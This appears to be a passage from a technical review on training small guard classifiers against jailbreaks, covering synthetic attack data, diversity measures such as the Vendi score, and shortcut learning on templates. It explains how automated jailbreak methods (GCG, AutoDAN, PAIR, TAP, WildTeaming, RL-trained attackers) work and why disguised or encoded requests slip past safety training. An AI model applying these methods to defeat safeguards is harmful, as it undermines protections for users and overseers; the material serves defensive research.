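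The teacher, Llama Guard 3, also failed on CipherChat, which points to a limit of distillation. If the teacher can't recognise an encoded request, it can't label one correctly for the student. Wrapping can complement distillation here, because the developer can have the plain request labelled first and encode it afterwards.

Rao and colleagues provide better evidence that the two kinds of variety have different effects. Their training data contains both plain synthetic requests and disguised ones, and they retrained their guard twice, leaving out one kind each time. The F1 score for the public test sets is an average over five of them.

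| Training data | F1 on disguised prompts | F1 on public prompt tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| Without disguised synthetic prompts | 77.1 | 84.6 |
| Without plain synthetic prompts | 85.7 | 83.6 |

Removing the disguised prompts from the training data lowered the score on disguised test prompts by 8.4 points. Removing the plain ones did not lower that score, but it lowered the score on the public tests by 2.5 points. These results do not fully separate the effects of the two kinds of prompt, because Rao and colleagues made the disguised prompts by rewriting plain requests. Removing the plain prompts therefore left some of the variety in subject matter in the disguised ones.

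In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware AI describes a more recent guard model whose training data is designed to vary requests and disguises separately. Its developers divided their policy into 2,940 narrow subcategories and generated requests for each. They then applied more than 60 attack patterns, along with encodings and changes of format, to both harmful and harmless requests. Their source data contains about 74,000 examples with an attack pattern and 210,000 with an encoding or other mechanical change. A developer can therefore add more requests without adding more disguises, or the reverse.

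### Generators that need no jailbreak

Anthropic avoided refusals by using a model without harmlessness training, often called a helpful-only model. Alibaba's Qwen Team took a similar approach in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), using base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training, to write unsafe responses. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes harmful text generated by an "uncensored" open model, also without a jailbreak. HarmAug used a model stripped of its safety training to write the harmful answers, and jailbroke only the model that wrote the requests.

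Lee and colleagues compared several request generators, all with the same prompt and the same opening words. The closest comparison is between the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Requests from both gave the student an average F1 of 73.5, with AUPRCs of 81.9 and 81.2 respectively. A Llama 2 model stripped of its safety training gave an F1 of 73.9 and an AUPRC of 82.1. Gemma, the smallest generator, gave the highest AUPRC, 83.6. Once a generator was jailbroken, its safety training made little difference, and there is no sign that jailbreaking produces better requests than an unrestricted model does.

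Jailbreaking lets a developer who has only a safety-trained model use it to write requests for the training data, provided that the developer can also write the start of the model's reply. Anyone with a suitable helpful-only or base model can skip this step and avoid the refusals that come with it. Those refusals can do real damage if they get into the data. The HaloGuard developers found that a translation model had refused in Swahili and that their English keyword filter had let the refusal through as a harmless example.

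However, getting past refusals does not guarantee useful data. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model asked for unsafe examples tends to follow its own definition of unsafe instead of the developer's policy. It also often produces harmless examples, and training on these labelled as harmful leads to over-refusal. A very compliant generator can also leave a dataset with too few refusals. *Aegis2.0* (2025) used an early Mistral model that answered many harmful requests, so another model had to generate 5,200 more refusals. Another way to widen the range of examples is to use many generators, as *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) did with 74 open models.

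### HarmAug against newer guards

HarmAug's guard did fairly well against larger models. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) compared the released version with Llama Guard 3 and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. On HarmBench, HarmAug's guard caught 85% of harmful prompts, compared with 75% for Llama Guard 3 and 76% for Llama Guard 4. On ToxicChat it caught 81%, while the larger guards caught about half. But it also raised more false alarms. On JailbreakBench it flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 23% for Llama Guard 3 and 14% for Llama Guard 4.

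Newer small guards are probably better. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 600 million parameters, and its developers trained the series on 1.19 million examples. Scores from different papers are hard to compare directly, but both teams also tested WildGuard, which can serve as a common reference. On HarmAug's four datasets, Lee and colleagues' student averaged about one point of F1 below WildGuard. The small Qwen3Guard averaged nearly three points above WildGuard when borderline content counted as harmless, but nearly three below when such content counted as harmful. HaloGuard 1.0, with 800 million parameters, averaged 90.9 on seven prompt datasets, higher than every other open guard in its comparison, including some with up to 27 billion parameters.

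Guard models have improved less at judging responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that Nemotron-3.5-Safety, a guard with 4 billion parameters, scores 85.3 on HarmBench responses and 77.6 on WildGuardMix responses. Two years earlier, HarmAug's student model scored 83.3 and 75.8 with about a ninth of the parameters.

Small guards can now do well without jailbroken generators. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter guard on WildGuardMix prompts, adding labels but no new requests. Its average score was within two points of the best larger guard's for both prompts and responses. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used the same teacher as HarmAug and about 97,000 prompts from public datasets. Their students matched Llama Guard 3 on adversarial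 text, within the margin of error, but Llama Guard 3 did better on clean prompts. They treated jailbreak detection as a separate problem and left it out.

Disguised prompts remain difficult even for much larger guards. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guards on 1,445 prompts covering 12 categories of attack. The most accurate guard, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, missed 18% of the harmful prompts.

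## Are template collections less varied than iteratively generated attacks?

Disguised prompts still get past good guard models, so a developer will want as many kinds of disguise in the training data as possible. The evidence doesn't show that template collections are generally less varied than attacks a program writes afresh. One large collection of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared contains more distinct tactics than a comparable number of attacks from PAIR, and one well-known search program produces nearly the same attack every time. But a training set that wraps many requests in a few templates contains few disguises, however large it is. The comparison also depends a good deal on how researchers measure variety.

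### Three simple measures

The most direct measure of variety is the number of distinct tactics. A language model lists the tactics in each attack and briefly defines them, then a clustering program groups definitions that mean nearly the same thing. Each group counts as one tactic. The count is easy to interpret, but it grows with the number of attacks in the sample and depends on how finely the program separates tactics.

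Another measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and their cosine similarity is close to 1. Researchers average the similarity over all pairs of attacks, and a lower average indicates more variety.

An attack's embedding mostly reflects what the attacker is asking for. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks built from 50 harmful requests. In one of their four set-ups, two attacks with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered this to 0.65, whereas changing the request lowered it to 0.35. The other set-ups showed the same pattern. A collection can therefore have a low average similarity because it covers many subjects, even if it uses only a few strategies.

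Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, avoided part of this problem by comparing successful attacks on the same request. They gave each method $c$ attempts per request and recorded $\text{ASR}_c^{@i}$, the share of requests for which it found $i$ different attacks that worked. Two attacks counted as different if their embedding similarity was below 0.75. They then averaged the results for one attack up to $n$ attacks:

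$$\text{ASR}_c^{\times n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{ASR}_c^{@i}$$

The evaluation used 30 attempts and set $n$ to 5. A method that finds only one distinct attack per request can average at most 20. It scores 100 for $i=1$ if it finds a working attack for every request, and zero for the other four terms.

### The effective size of 10,000 prompts

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare habitats. A wood with 50 species is less diverse than one with ten equally common species if almost all of its trees are oaks. Ecologists therefore calculate an effective number of species, which accounts for how common each species is. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends this idea to any collection in which the similarity between items can be measured.

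To calculate the Vendi score of $n$ prompts, put the similarity of every pair into a table $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Each prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself. Then divide the table by $n$ and find its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$. These are never negative and add up to 1, so each can be read as the share of the collection that follows one independent pattern. The score is

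$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. If all the prompts are identical, the score is 1. If no two have anything in common, it is $n$.

In the running example, a developer wraps 500 requests in 20 templates. Suppose that two prompts are half similar if they share a template, half similar if they share a request, and otherwise not similar at all. Friedman and Dieng used the same rule for a toy collection of coloured shapes. The 10,000 prompts then have these eigenvalues:

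| Eigenvalue | How many | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 1 | What the whole collection has in common |
| 0.025 | 19 | Differences between templates |
| 0.001 | 499 | Differences between requests |
| 0 | 9,481 | Anything beyond the template and the request |

They add up to 1, as they should. The sum in the formula is $0.095 + 1.752 + 3.447 = 5.294$, and $e^{5.294}$ is about 199. By this measure, the 10,000 prompts are only as varied as 199 prompts with nothing in common.

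With $T$ templates and $R$ requests, the score is close to $2\sqrt{TR}$, so doubling either number multiplies the score by about 1.4. Adding either 20 templates or 500 requests would double the data to 20,000 prompts and raise the score to about 282.

This equal treatment comes from the half-and-half rule. If two prompts instead count as identical when they share a template and as completely different otherwise, the original collection scores exactly 20. Adding 500 requests leaves the score at 20, and adding 20 templates raises it to 40. This template-only rule is closer to what matters for a guard model that already recognises plain requests and only misses new disguises.

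*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to rare items and to duplicates. The score of infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates and equals 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. It also favours new templates, even under the half-and-half rule, because the developer reuses each template far more often than each request.

| Collection | Prompts | Vendi score | Vendi score, template only | Vendi score of infinite order | Mean pairwise similarity |
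|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 requests, 20 templates | 10,000 | 199 | 20 | 38 | 0.026 |
| 500 requests, 40 templates | 20,000 | 282 | 40 | 74 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 requests, 20 templates | 20,000 | 282 | 20 | 39 | 0.025 |

The mean similarity is very low in all three cases because most pairs share neither a template nor a request, and these pairs dominate the average. A low mean therefore doesn't show that a collection is extremely varied. Friedman and Dieng make the same criticism, that average similarity becomes less sensitive as a collection becomes more varied.

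### Where the search programs start and stop

The best-known search programs are designed to find an attack that works, and to vary their attacks only as far as that helps the search. How much the attacks differ depends largely on where the search starts and when it stops.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces GCG, which adds a string of tokens to a request and scores the string by how likely the target model is to begin its reply with agreement. At each step, GCG uses the target's gradients to find possible replacements for single tokens, tests a random sample of them and keeps the best one. It can also search across many requests at once for a single string that works on all of them. Such a string is in effect a template made of gibberish. A developer who adds it to 500 requests gets 500 prompts that share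 the same string, even though the string came from a search.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from one handwritten jailbreak template, which a language model rewrites many times to create a starting population. The program scores each version by how likely the target model is to begin its reply by agreeing, keeps the best ones, swaps sentences and words between them, and has the language model rewrite some of the results. Liu and colleagues kept the population close to the original jailbreak because that jailbreak already worked in some situations. They wanted enough variety to stop the search from getting stuck, but they did not intend the program to invent a different kind of attack.

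*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, which gives an attacking model a goal and one of three sets of instructions, based on logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play. After each failed attempt, the attacking model receives the target's reply and a judge's score. Chao and colleagues usually ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so they searched mostly by starting new conversations rather than by revising an attack many times. PAIR stops at the first success, so it needs only about ten queries per success against the open model Vicuna, compared with roughly 256,000 for GCG, but each run yields only one attack per request.

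TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), turns each of PAIR's conversations into a tree. The attacking model writes several variations at each step. An evaluator discards those that look unlikely to work, the target answers the rest, and the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, but on only 48% when it wrote one variation at a time. Discarding weak prompts mainly saved queries. The extra branches don't necessarily make the final attacks more varied, because TAP also stops at the first success and keeps only the highest-scoring prompts at each step.

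### Counting tactics

Jiang and colleagues made the broadest count of tactics. They started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged in two public logs of real chatbot use, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, read around 200 of them, and listed 35 tactics by hand. They then had GPT-4 identify the tactics in all the prompts, matching them to the list and defining any new ones, such as blaming the model in advance for not complying and hiding harm in humour.

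One study counted the tactics in published templates and in generated attacks. The templates included 666 from Shen and colleagues' "Do Anything Now" collection and 1,400 prompts from TrustLLM, a public benchmark.

| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 16,854 | 6.3 | 5,688 |
| "Do Anything Now" | 666 | 6.6 | 510 |
| TrustLLM | 1,400 | 3.2 | 280 |
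| PAIR | 400 | 4.6 | 162 |
| TAP | 398 | 4.7 | 149 |

Both sets of templates contain more distinct tactics than PAIR's or TAP's attacks, but the sample sizes differ greatly. Chatbot users' prompts contain the most, partly because that sample is 42 times as large as PAIR's.

Dividing by the number of prompts doesn't solve this, because it penalises large samples. The more prompts one has read, the less likely the next one is to contain a new tactic. For example, the two chat logs had 2,526 and 3,903 distinct tactics separately but 5,688 together, compared with the 6,429 they would have had if none overlapped. Ranked by distinct tactics per prompt, the "Do Anything Now" templates would come first with 0.77, followed by PAIR with 0.41, TAP with 0.37, chatbot users with 0.34 and TrustLLM with 0.20.

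A fair comparison would count the tactics in equal-sized samples from each source. Jiang and colleagues did not report this, but their totals are enough to compare the "Do Anything Now" templates with PAIR. Since new tactics become rarer as a sample grows, a random 400 of the 666 templates should contain at least 400/666 of the 510 tactics, or about 306. PAIR's 400 attacks contained 162. Part of the difference arises because each template contains more tactics, but a sample of templates with as many tactics in total as PAIR's attacks, counting repeats, should still contain at least 216 distinct ones. Sample size therefore can't explain why this template collection looks more varied than PAIR. For chatbot users, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 135 tactics in 400 prompts. Because this is below PAIR's 162, it doesn't show whether their prompts are more varied than PAIR's attacks.

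Repeated wrappers cause a different problem, because a collection's measured variety depends on whether a researcher counts templates or wrapped prompts. The "Do Anything Now" figure is a count over templates. In the running example, 20 such templates with 6.6 tactics each would have at most about 130 distinct tactics between them, and wrapping 500 requests in each would produce 10,000 prompts with the same 130. The collection would look quite varied if only the templates were counted, but very repetitive if the wrapped prompts were. This may partly explain why TrustLLM does badly, since Jiang and colleagues describe its jailbreaks as simple and templated. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for each request, so they don't repeat a wrapper word for word, but they can still repeat a tactic.

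PAIR and TAP are at least easy to compare with each other, because their samples are almost the same size. TAP's branching search produced slightly fewer distinct tactics than PAIR did.

Counts like these may also exaggerate how much the tactics differ in practice. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) used a program to describe 1,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a training set that Jiang and colleagues built from their tactics, with a small number of general features. They then asked the small open model Mistral 7B to write attacks using either four of the top 20 features or four tactics from the 500 largest of Jiang and colleagues' groups. They scored the results with the measure for finding up to five distinct attacks.

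| Target | 500 groups of tactics | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.9 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71.2 | 60.6 |

Twenty features did about as well as 500 groups on two of the three targets, so many of the groups may be minor variations on one another. However, Mistral wrote both sets of attacks, and patterns in its writing may have hidden some real differences. The Gemini result suggests that the groups vary more. Bravansky and colleagues had discarded features that appeared in fewer than 5% of the prompts, and they suspect that Gemini was vulnerable to some of those rare features.

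### Finding a second attack

Jiang and colleagues also developed an attack method, WildTeaming, and compared it with the search programs. WildTeaming randomly picks several of the tactics mined from human-written jailbreaks and has a language model rewrite the request using them. Two classifiers discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or are no longer very harmful. The method isn't an iterative search, because it doesn't revise an attack after seeing the target's response.

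They tested the methods on 159 HarmBench requests. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna:

| Method | ASR | Up to five distinct attacks | Similarity, first five successes | Similarity, all successes | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 55 |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 36 |

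The three methods have similar ASRs but differ much more in their ability to find several attacks for the same request. AutoDAN's score of 19.4 is almost the maximum for a method that finds only one attack per request, which is expected because it is designed to stay close to its starting template. GCG's ASR was 89.9%, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure its variety because making 30 attempts on a single request would have taken about 15 hours on one high-end processor.

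The other columns show that the comparison depends heavily on the measure. Average similarity over all successful attacks doesn't distinguish WildTeaming from PAIR at all, probably because most pairs involve different requests and so have low similarity. AutoDAN's attacks are nearly identical even across requests, yet it has a higher tactic count than PAIR. This is probably because a long handwritten jailbreak contains many tactics, so even a set of near copies can have a high count.

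WildTeaming's lead over PAIR was smaller on the commercial models, at 15 points on GPT-4 and 5 on GPT-3.5. The comparison also favours WildTeaming because it draws new tactics for every attempt, while PAIR's attacking model uses the same instructions throughout. PAIR might do better if its instructions changed each time.

A more serious gap for this question is that nobody tested ordinary templates in the same way. Someone could try 30 "Do Anything Now" templates on each request and calculate the same score. The templates would probably score well on difference, since people wrote them separately, but badly on success against models already trained on them.

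Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, come closer to a direct comparison. They took 200 requests and tested "Do Anything Now" template prompts and TAP attacks based on them on ten models. They had generated the TAP attacks against four other models, all small and open. The template prompts succeeded 27% of the time and got at least one harmful answer to 42% of the requests, compared with 52% and 66% for the TAP attacks.

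TAP's attacks were clearly stronger. But using several prompts per request raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points for the templates and 14 for TAP, which suggests that the templates complemented each other about as well as the TAP attacks did. This is only a rough indication, because the gain also depends on how many prompts each request had and doesn't measure how different the attacks were.

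### Do PAIR and TAP repeat themselves?

*SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) says that both programs suffer from mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing a few kinds of output. It reports that TAP mostly writes role-play, fictional scenarios and direct questions, and may miss attacks based on code unless the request mentions code. The paper offers this observation in support of its own method, which generated 51,000 prompts by asking for nine kinds of prompt on each topic. Specifying the kinds in advance guarantees variety, but only among kinds that someone has thought of.

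The figures from Jiang and colleagues partly support the claim that iteratively generated attacks lack variety. PAIR and TAP each used around 150 distinct tactics in 400 attacks, so they are not confined to three or four. But PAIR often failed to find five different attacks on the same request, even against a weak model like Vicuna.

Some of this repetition may come from PAIR's instructions. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR with each of its three sets of instructions on 100 HarmBench requests, using one conversation of up to three rounds each time.

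| Instructions | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53% | 61% |
| Logical argument | 55% | 64% |
| Appeal to authority | 69% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 88% | 93% |

Each set of instructions succeeded on requests where the others failed, so a developer who collects PAIR attacks with only one of them would miss many of the attacks that PAIR can find. Maple and colleagues describe the three sets as complementary, but part of the gain must come from having three tries. The attacking model chooses its words partly at random, so running the same instructions three times would also succeed on more requests than running them once. If the three outcomes on each request were independent, the Mistral results would combine to 93%, slightly more than the observed 88%. Comparing the three different sets with three runs of the best one would show whether the instructions themselves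 make a difference.

Training an attacker, instead of just giving it instructions, can make the repetition worse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model whose only reward was for successful attacks. The defending model also trained on the successful attacks as they came in. To track variety, Tava measured the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the distance before training:

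$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_{b} d_b(u)}{\sum_{b} d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks on request $b$ after $u$ training updates to the attacker. A value of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original variety.

After 24 updates, three separate runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial variety, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety first rose above its starting level, by 41% in one and 66% in the other, before it fell. A developer who stopped early could have had more varied attacks, though much less successful ones.

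The narrowing appeared in all three runs, but the experiment had no comparison attacker with a different reward, so it can't separate the variety lost by rewarding only success from the variety lost through other features of the training. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that variety had fallen below the chosen threshold, so the margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow.

### Rewarding variety directly

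If rewarding only success makes an attacker model's prompts less varied, the obvious remedy is to reward variety as well. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, do this early in training, because strict rewards for success at the start tend to leave the model repeating a few kinds of attack. They reward the model for producing groups of prompts that differ from each other and for staying on the topic of the request. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a system that trains several attackers to behave differently and stores their attacks in an archive organised by kind. The system covered more kinds of attack than two standard training methods, and the method that ignored variety altogether covered the fewest.

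*AutoRISE* (2026) describes an AI agent that develops attack strategies over repeated cycles. After each cycle, the agent receives a score:

$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,d + 0.1\,v + 0.1\,h + 0.1\,m$$

Here $r$ is the success rate, $d$ is the average embedding dissimilarity between the jailbreak prompts, and $v$ is the share of prompts unlike any from the previous three cycles. The term $h$ is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and $m$ is the share of target systems with at least one. Success still has six times the weight of any other term. The dissimilarity term also has the weakness that Song and colleagues identified, since the agent could increase it by attacking a wider range of subjects in the same way.

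Song and colleagues found signs of this weakness when they compared ten attackers. The attacker by Guo and colleagues looked far more varied than SEMA, an attacker trained only on success, scoring 0.25 against 0.10 on raw embedding distance between attacks for the same request. After Song and colleagues removed information about the request from the embeddings, the scores were 0.17 and 0.14, so most of the apparent difference had disappeared.

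Their own attacker therefore earns a reward for variety only after this correction. It writes attacks that unfold over several messages, and during training it makes a group of attempts on each request. One reward favours strategies that are rare in the rest of the group. Another favours wording that differs from the most similar other attack in the group and from attacks earlier in training. An attempt earns either reward only if it works reasonably well. Without that condition, variety rose from 0.26 to 0.32 in a small test, but success on the first try fell from 67% to 41%.

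With the condition in place, variety did little to reduce the attacker's success. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker succeeded within ten tries on 98.8% of the requests in AdvBench, another public collection, compared with 97.1% for SEMA. Its variety score, measured with the request removed, was about twice SEMA's.

Unlike the WildTeaming counts, Song and colleagues' comparison uses equal numbers of successful attacks. They put each method's successful attacks in random order, counted how many distinct strategies had appeared after each attack, and averaged the counts over 80 orders, a procedure ecologists call rarefaction. For the same number of successful attacks, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, depending on the target. The strategies that worked also differed between targets. Fictional settings were the most common successful strategy against GPT-5-mini,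 while Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to requests for step-by-step instructions. A collection of attacks that all work on one model may therefore leave out the strategies that would be most useful for training another.

These results show that a trained attacker can be much more varied than earlier ones, but not that it is more varied than people, because Song and colleagues compared their attacker only with other automated methods. The reward for neglected strategies relies on a fixed list drawn from earlier research, so it encourages the attacker to use more of the strategies researchers already know. Only the reward for unusual wording could lead it to a strategy that isn't on the list.

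## Why might a model trained on a few templates miss a new one?

In the running example, a guard model could do well in training just by memorising the 20 templates. It would then miss harmful requests in new templates. Classifiers have failed this way in experiments, although some models handle new templates better than memorisation alone would explain.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose the developer trains the guard on the 10,000 wrapped prompts, all harmful, and on 10,000 harmless prompts with no wrapper. The intended rule is to flag any prompt that makes a harmful request. But flagging any prompt that contains one of the 20 known wrappers would also separate the two sets. This second rule is a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in training without being the reason for it.

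| Wrapper | Intent | Prompts in one-sided data | Prompts in balanced data | Rule: flag known wrappers | Rule: flag harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Harmful | 10,000 | 5,000 | Right | Right |
| None | Harmless | 10,000 | 10,000 | Right | Right |
| Known | Harmless | 0 | 5,000 | Wrong, blocks it | Right |
| New | Harmful | 0 | 0 | Wrong, misses it | Right |

With the one-sided data, both rules classify all 20,000 training prompts correctly and disagree only on kinds of prompt that the data doesn't contain. Adding the 500 plain harmful requests wouldn't rule out the shortcut, because the guard could flag every prompt with a known wrapper and judge intent only when there is no wrapper.

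A small calculation shows why training might favour the shortcut. Suppose the guard gives each prompt the score

$$z = a\,w + b\,h + c$$

where $w$ is the strength of the signal that a known wrapper is present, $h$ is the strength of the signal that the request is harmful, and training sets $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the one-sided data the two signals always occur together, with strengths $s_w$ and $s_h$. Training by gradient descent repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If $a$ and $b$ start at zero, they grow in proportion to $s_w$ and $s_h$, so their contributions to the score have the ratio

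$$\frac{a\,s_w}{b\,s_h} = \frac{s_w^2}{s_h^2}$$

If the wrapper signal is three times as strong as the request signal, it accounts for 90% of the difference in score between harmful and harmless training prompts. A harmful request in a completely new wrapper then scores only 10% of the way from a typical harmless score to a typical harmful one, while a harmless request in an old wrapper scores 90% of the way. If the threshold is halfway, the guard misses the harmful request and flags the harmless one. Real guard models are much more complicated, but the wrapper may well be the stronger signal because it can be a page long when the request is only a sentence.

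Now suppose that half of the requests in each template are harmless. Flagging every prompt with a known wrapper gets 5,000 of the 20,000 training prompts wrong, and is right on only half of the wrapped ones. Any weight on the wrapper raises the scores of harmful and harmless wrapped prompts equally, so the model has to learn to separate them by intent. The balance has to hold within each template, as it does in Wu and Wei's dataset.

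When the training data balances harmful and harmless prompts within each of the 20 templates, a guard can't tell which prompts are harmful from the template alone, but this doesn't guarantee that it will work on new templates. It could learn to find the request in each familiar template and judge it correctly, then fail when a new one encodes the request or splits it into pieces.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found a one-sided surface feature, meaning one that almost always accompanied the same label, in two widely used training sets. Guards trained on those sets had learned to rely on it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) offers a similar explanation for defended models that reject harmless prompts: the attacks in many training sets share a position in the prompt, a particular string or a narrow range of topics.

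### What a random test split hides

Developers often hold out a random tenth of their data to test a classifier. In the running example, that would be about 1,000 wrapped prompts, but each of their templates would still appear in about 450 training prompts. A classifier that relied on the shortcut would therefore get a perfect score on the test as well.

Holding out four whole templates gives a test set of 2,000 harmful prompts, and the shortcut catches none of them. A stricter split also holds out 100 of the requests, in case the guard has memorised them. This leaves 6,400 prompts for training (16 templates and 400 requests) and 400 for testing (4 templates and 100 requests). The other 3,200 prompts go unused because they combine a training template with a held-out request or a held-out template with a training request.

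Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested a classifier on prompt injections, which try to override the instructions an application has given a model. The classifier scored 100% on a random split, where 70% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi held out three types of attack from training, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 66% for labelling every prompt malicious. The classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on but only 18% of obfuscated attacks, which it had not seen in training.

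Training on a quarter of the data gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it, so more data of the same kinds didn't help. But adding 24 examples of two missing attack types raised accuracy from 67% to 97% on a test of those types and harmless prompts. One would expect both results if the number of attack types matters more than the number of prompts.

The improvement carried over to attacks whose encodings and opening phrases were absent from the 24 examples, but the classifier had learned to treat any encoded text as an attack, not to recognise intent. On a further set of prompts with unfamiliar structures, it caught 96% of the malicious obfuscated ones but correctly passed only 9% of the harmless ones, down from 92% before the addition. The test with held-out templates did not reveal this fault because none of its harmless prompts was encoded. Such a test also needs harmless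 requests in the held-out templates.

Test results also depend on how much the held-out templates differ from the training ones. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a classifier tested on one category of jailbreak at a time, after training on the others. It was nearly perfect on categories that resembled others in the training data and did worst on ethical appeals, the most distinctive category. If a developer's 20 templates include five versions of the same persona, holding out one of those five barely tests whether the model can handle a new template.

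Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on the activations of four language models by holding out whole datasets. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. On a random split, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one 0.4% of the time. This rose to 8.8% when the test prompts came from a dataset the probe had never seen. The probes for the other three models had similar or larger gaps.

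Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could predict the label by recognising the source. But Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts caused the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts hardly changed the result, and a large gap remained on datasets with both labels, where recognising the source wouldn't be enough. New datasets also have new subjects and formats, which may make them harder to classify even without shortcuts.

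A larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Every probe scored above 98% on familiar datasets, but none caught more than 31% of HarmBench requests, which were absent from training. For three of the models, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless, but 83% or more after a paraphrase changed the structure. The requests weren't inside jailbreak templates, but the probes relied on their ordinary phrasing much as a model trained on a few templates might rely on the wording of those templates.

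### What safety training changes inside a model

A chatbot trained to refuse can go wrong in a similar way. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this in small models trained on an artificial language, which let them control exactly what the safety data contained. Each input combined task tokens, which stood for operations such as "design", with text tokens for the things to operate on. Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination. For example, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is safe. Safety training taught the models to produce a special empty output for unsafe combinations and to carry out the others as usual.

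Jain and colleagues measured where each input $x$ fell among the model's internal activations:

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_S \rVert$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for the input, and $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ are the average activations for unsafe and safe inputs. A positive value means the input is closer to the safe average. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, and stronger training methods moved the clusters further apart. Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed the same pattern.

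Safety training produced these clusters through a small, specialised change to the weights. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix before safety training, the matrix afterwards is $W + \Delta W$. The change $\Delta W$ had almost no effect on safe inputs. For unsafe inputs, it added a component in directions that the original weights hardly used, which moved those inputs into their own cluster.

The jailbreaks in this experiment included task tokens that never appeared in the safety data, although each performed the same operation as a token that did. They represent requests in a language or format that safety training left out. In the successful attacks, the weight change $\Delta W$ had little effect and the activations resembled those of safe inputs, so the model carried out the task. Two other kinds of jailbreak, which mixed safe and unsafe tasks, succeeded 97.2% and 31.5% of the time against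 one of the stronger training methods.

This supports the shortcut argument, with some reservations. The safety data contained no jailbreaks, so the experiment shows how a disguised request can get past a model whose safety training covered only plain ones. A new template might get past a model trained on 20 old templates in the same way, but Jain and colleagues did not test that. They also examined only successful attacks, so their results don't show how many new disguises fail. Exaggerating $\Delta W$ made one weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs, so the change seems to have responded to disguised requests, but too weakly.

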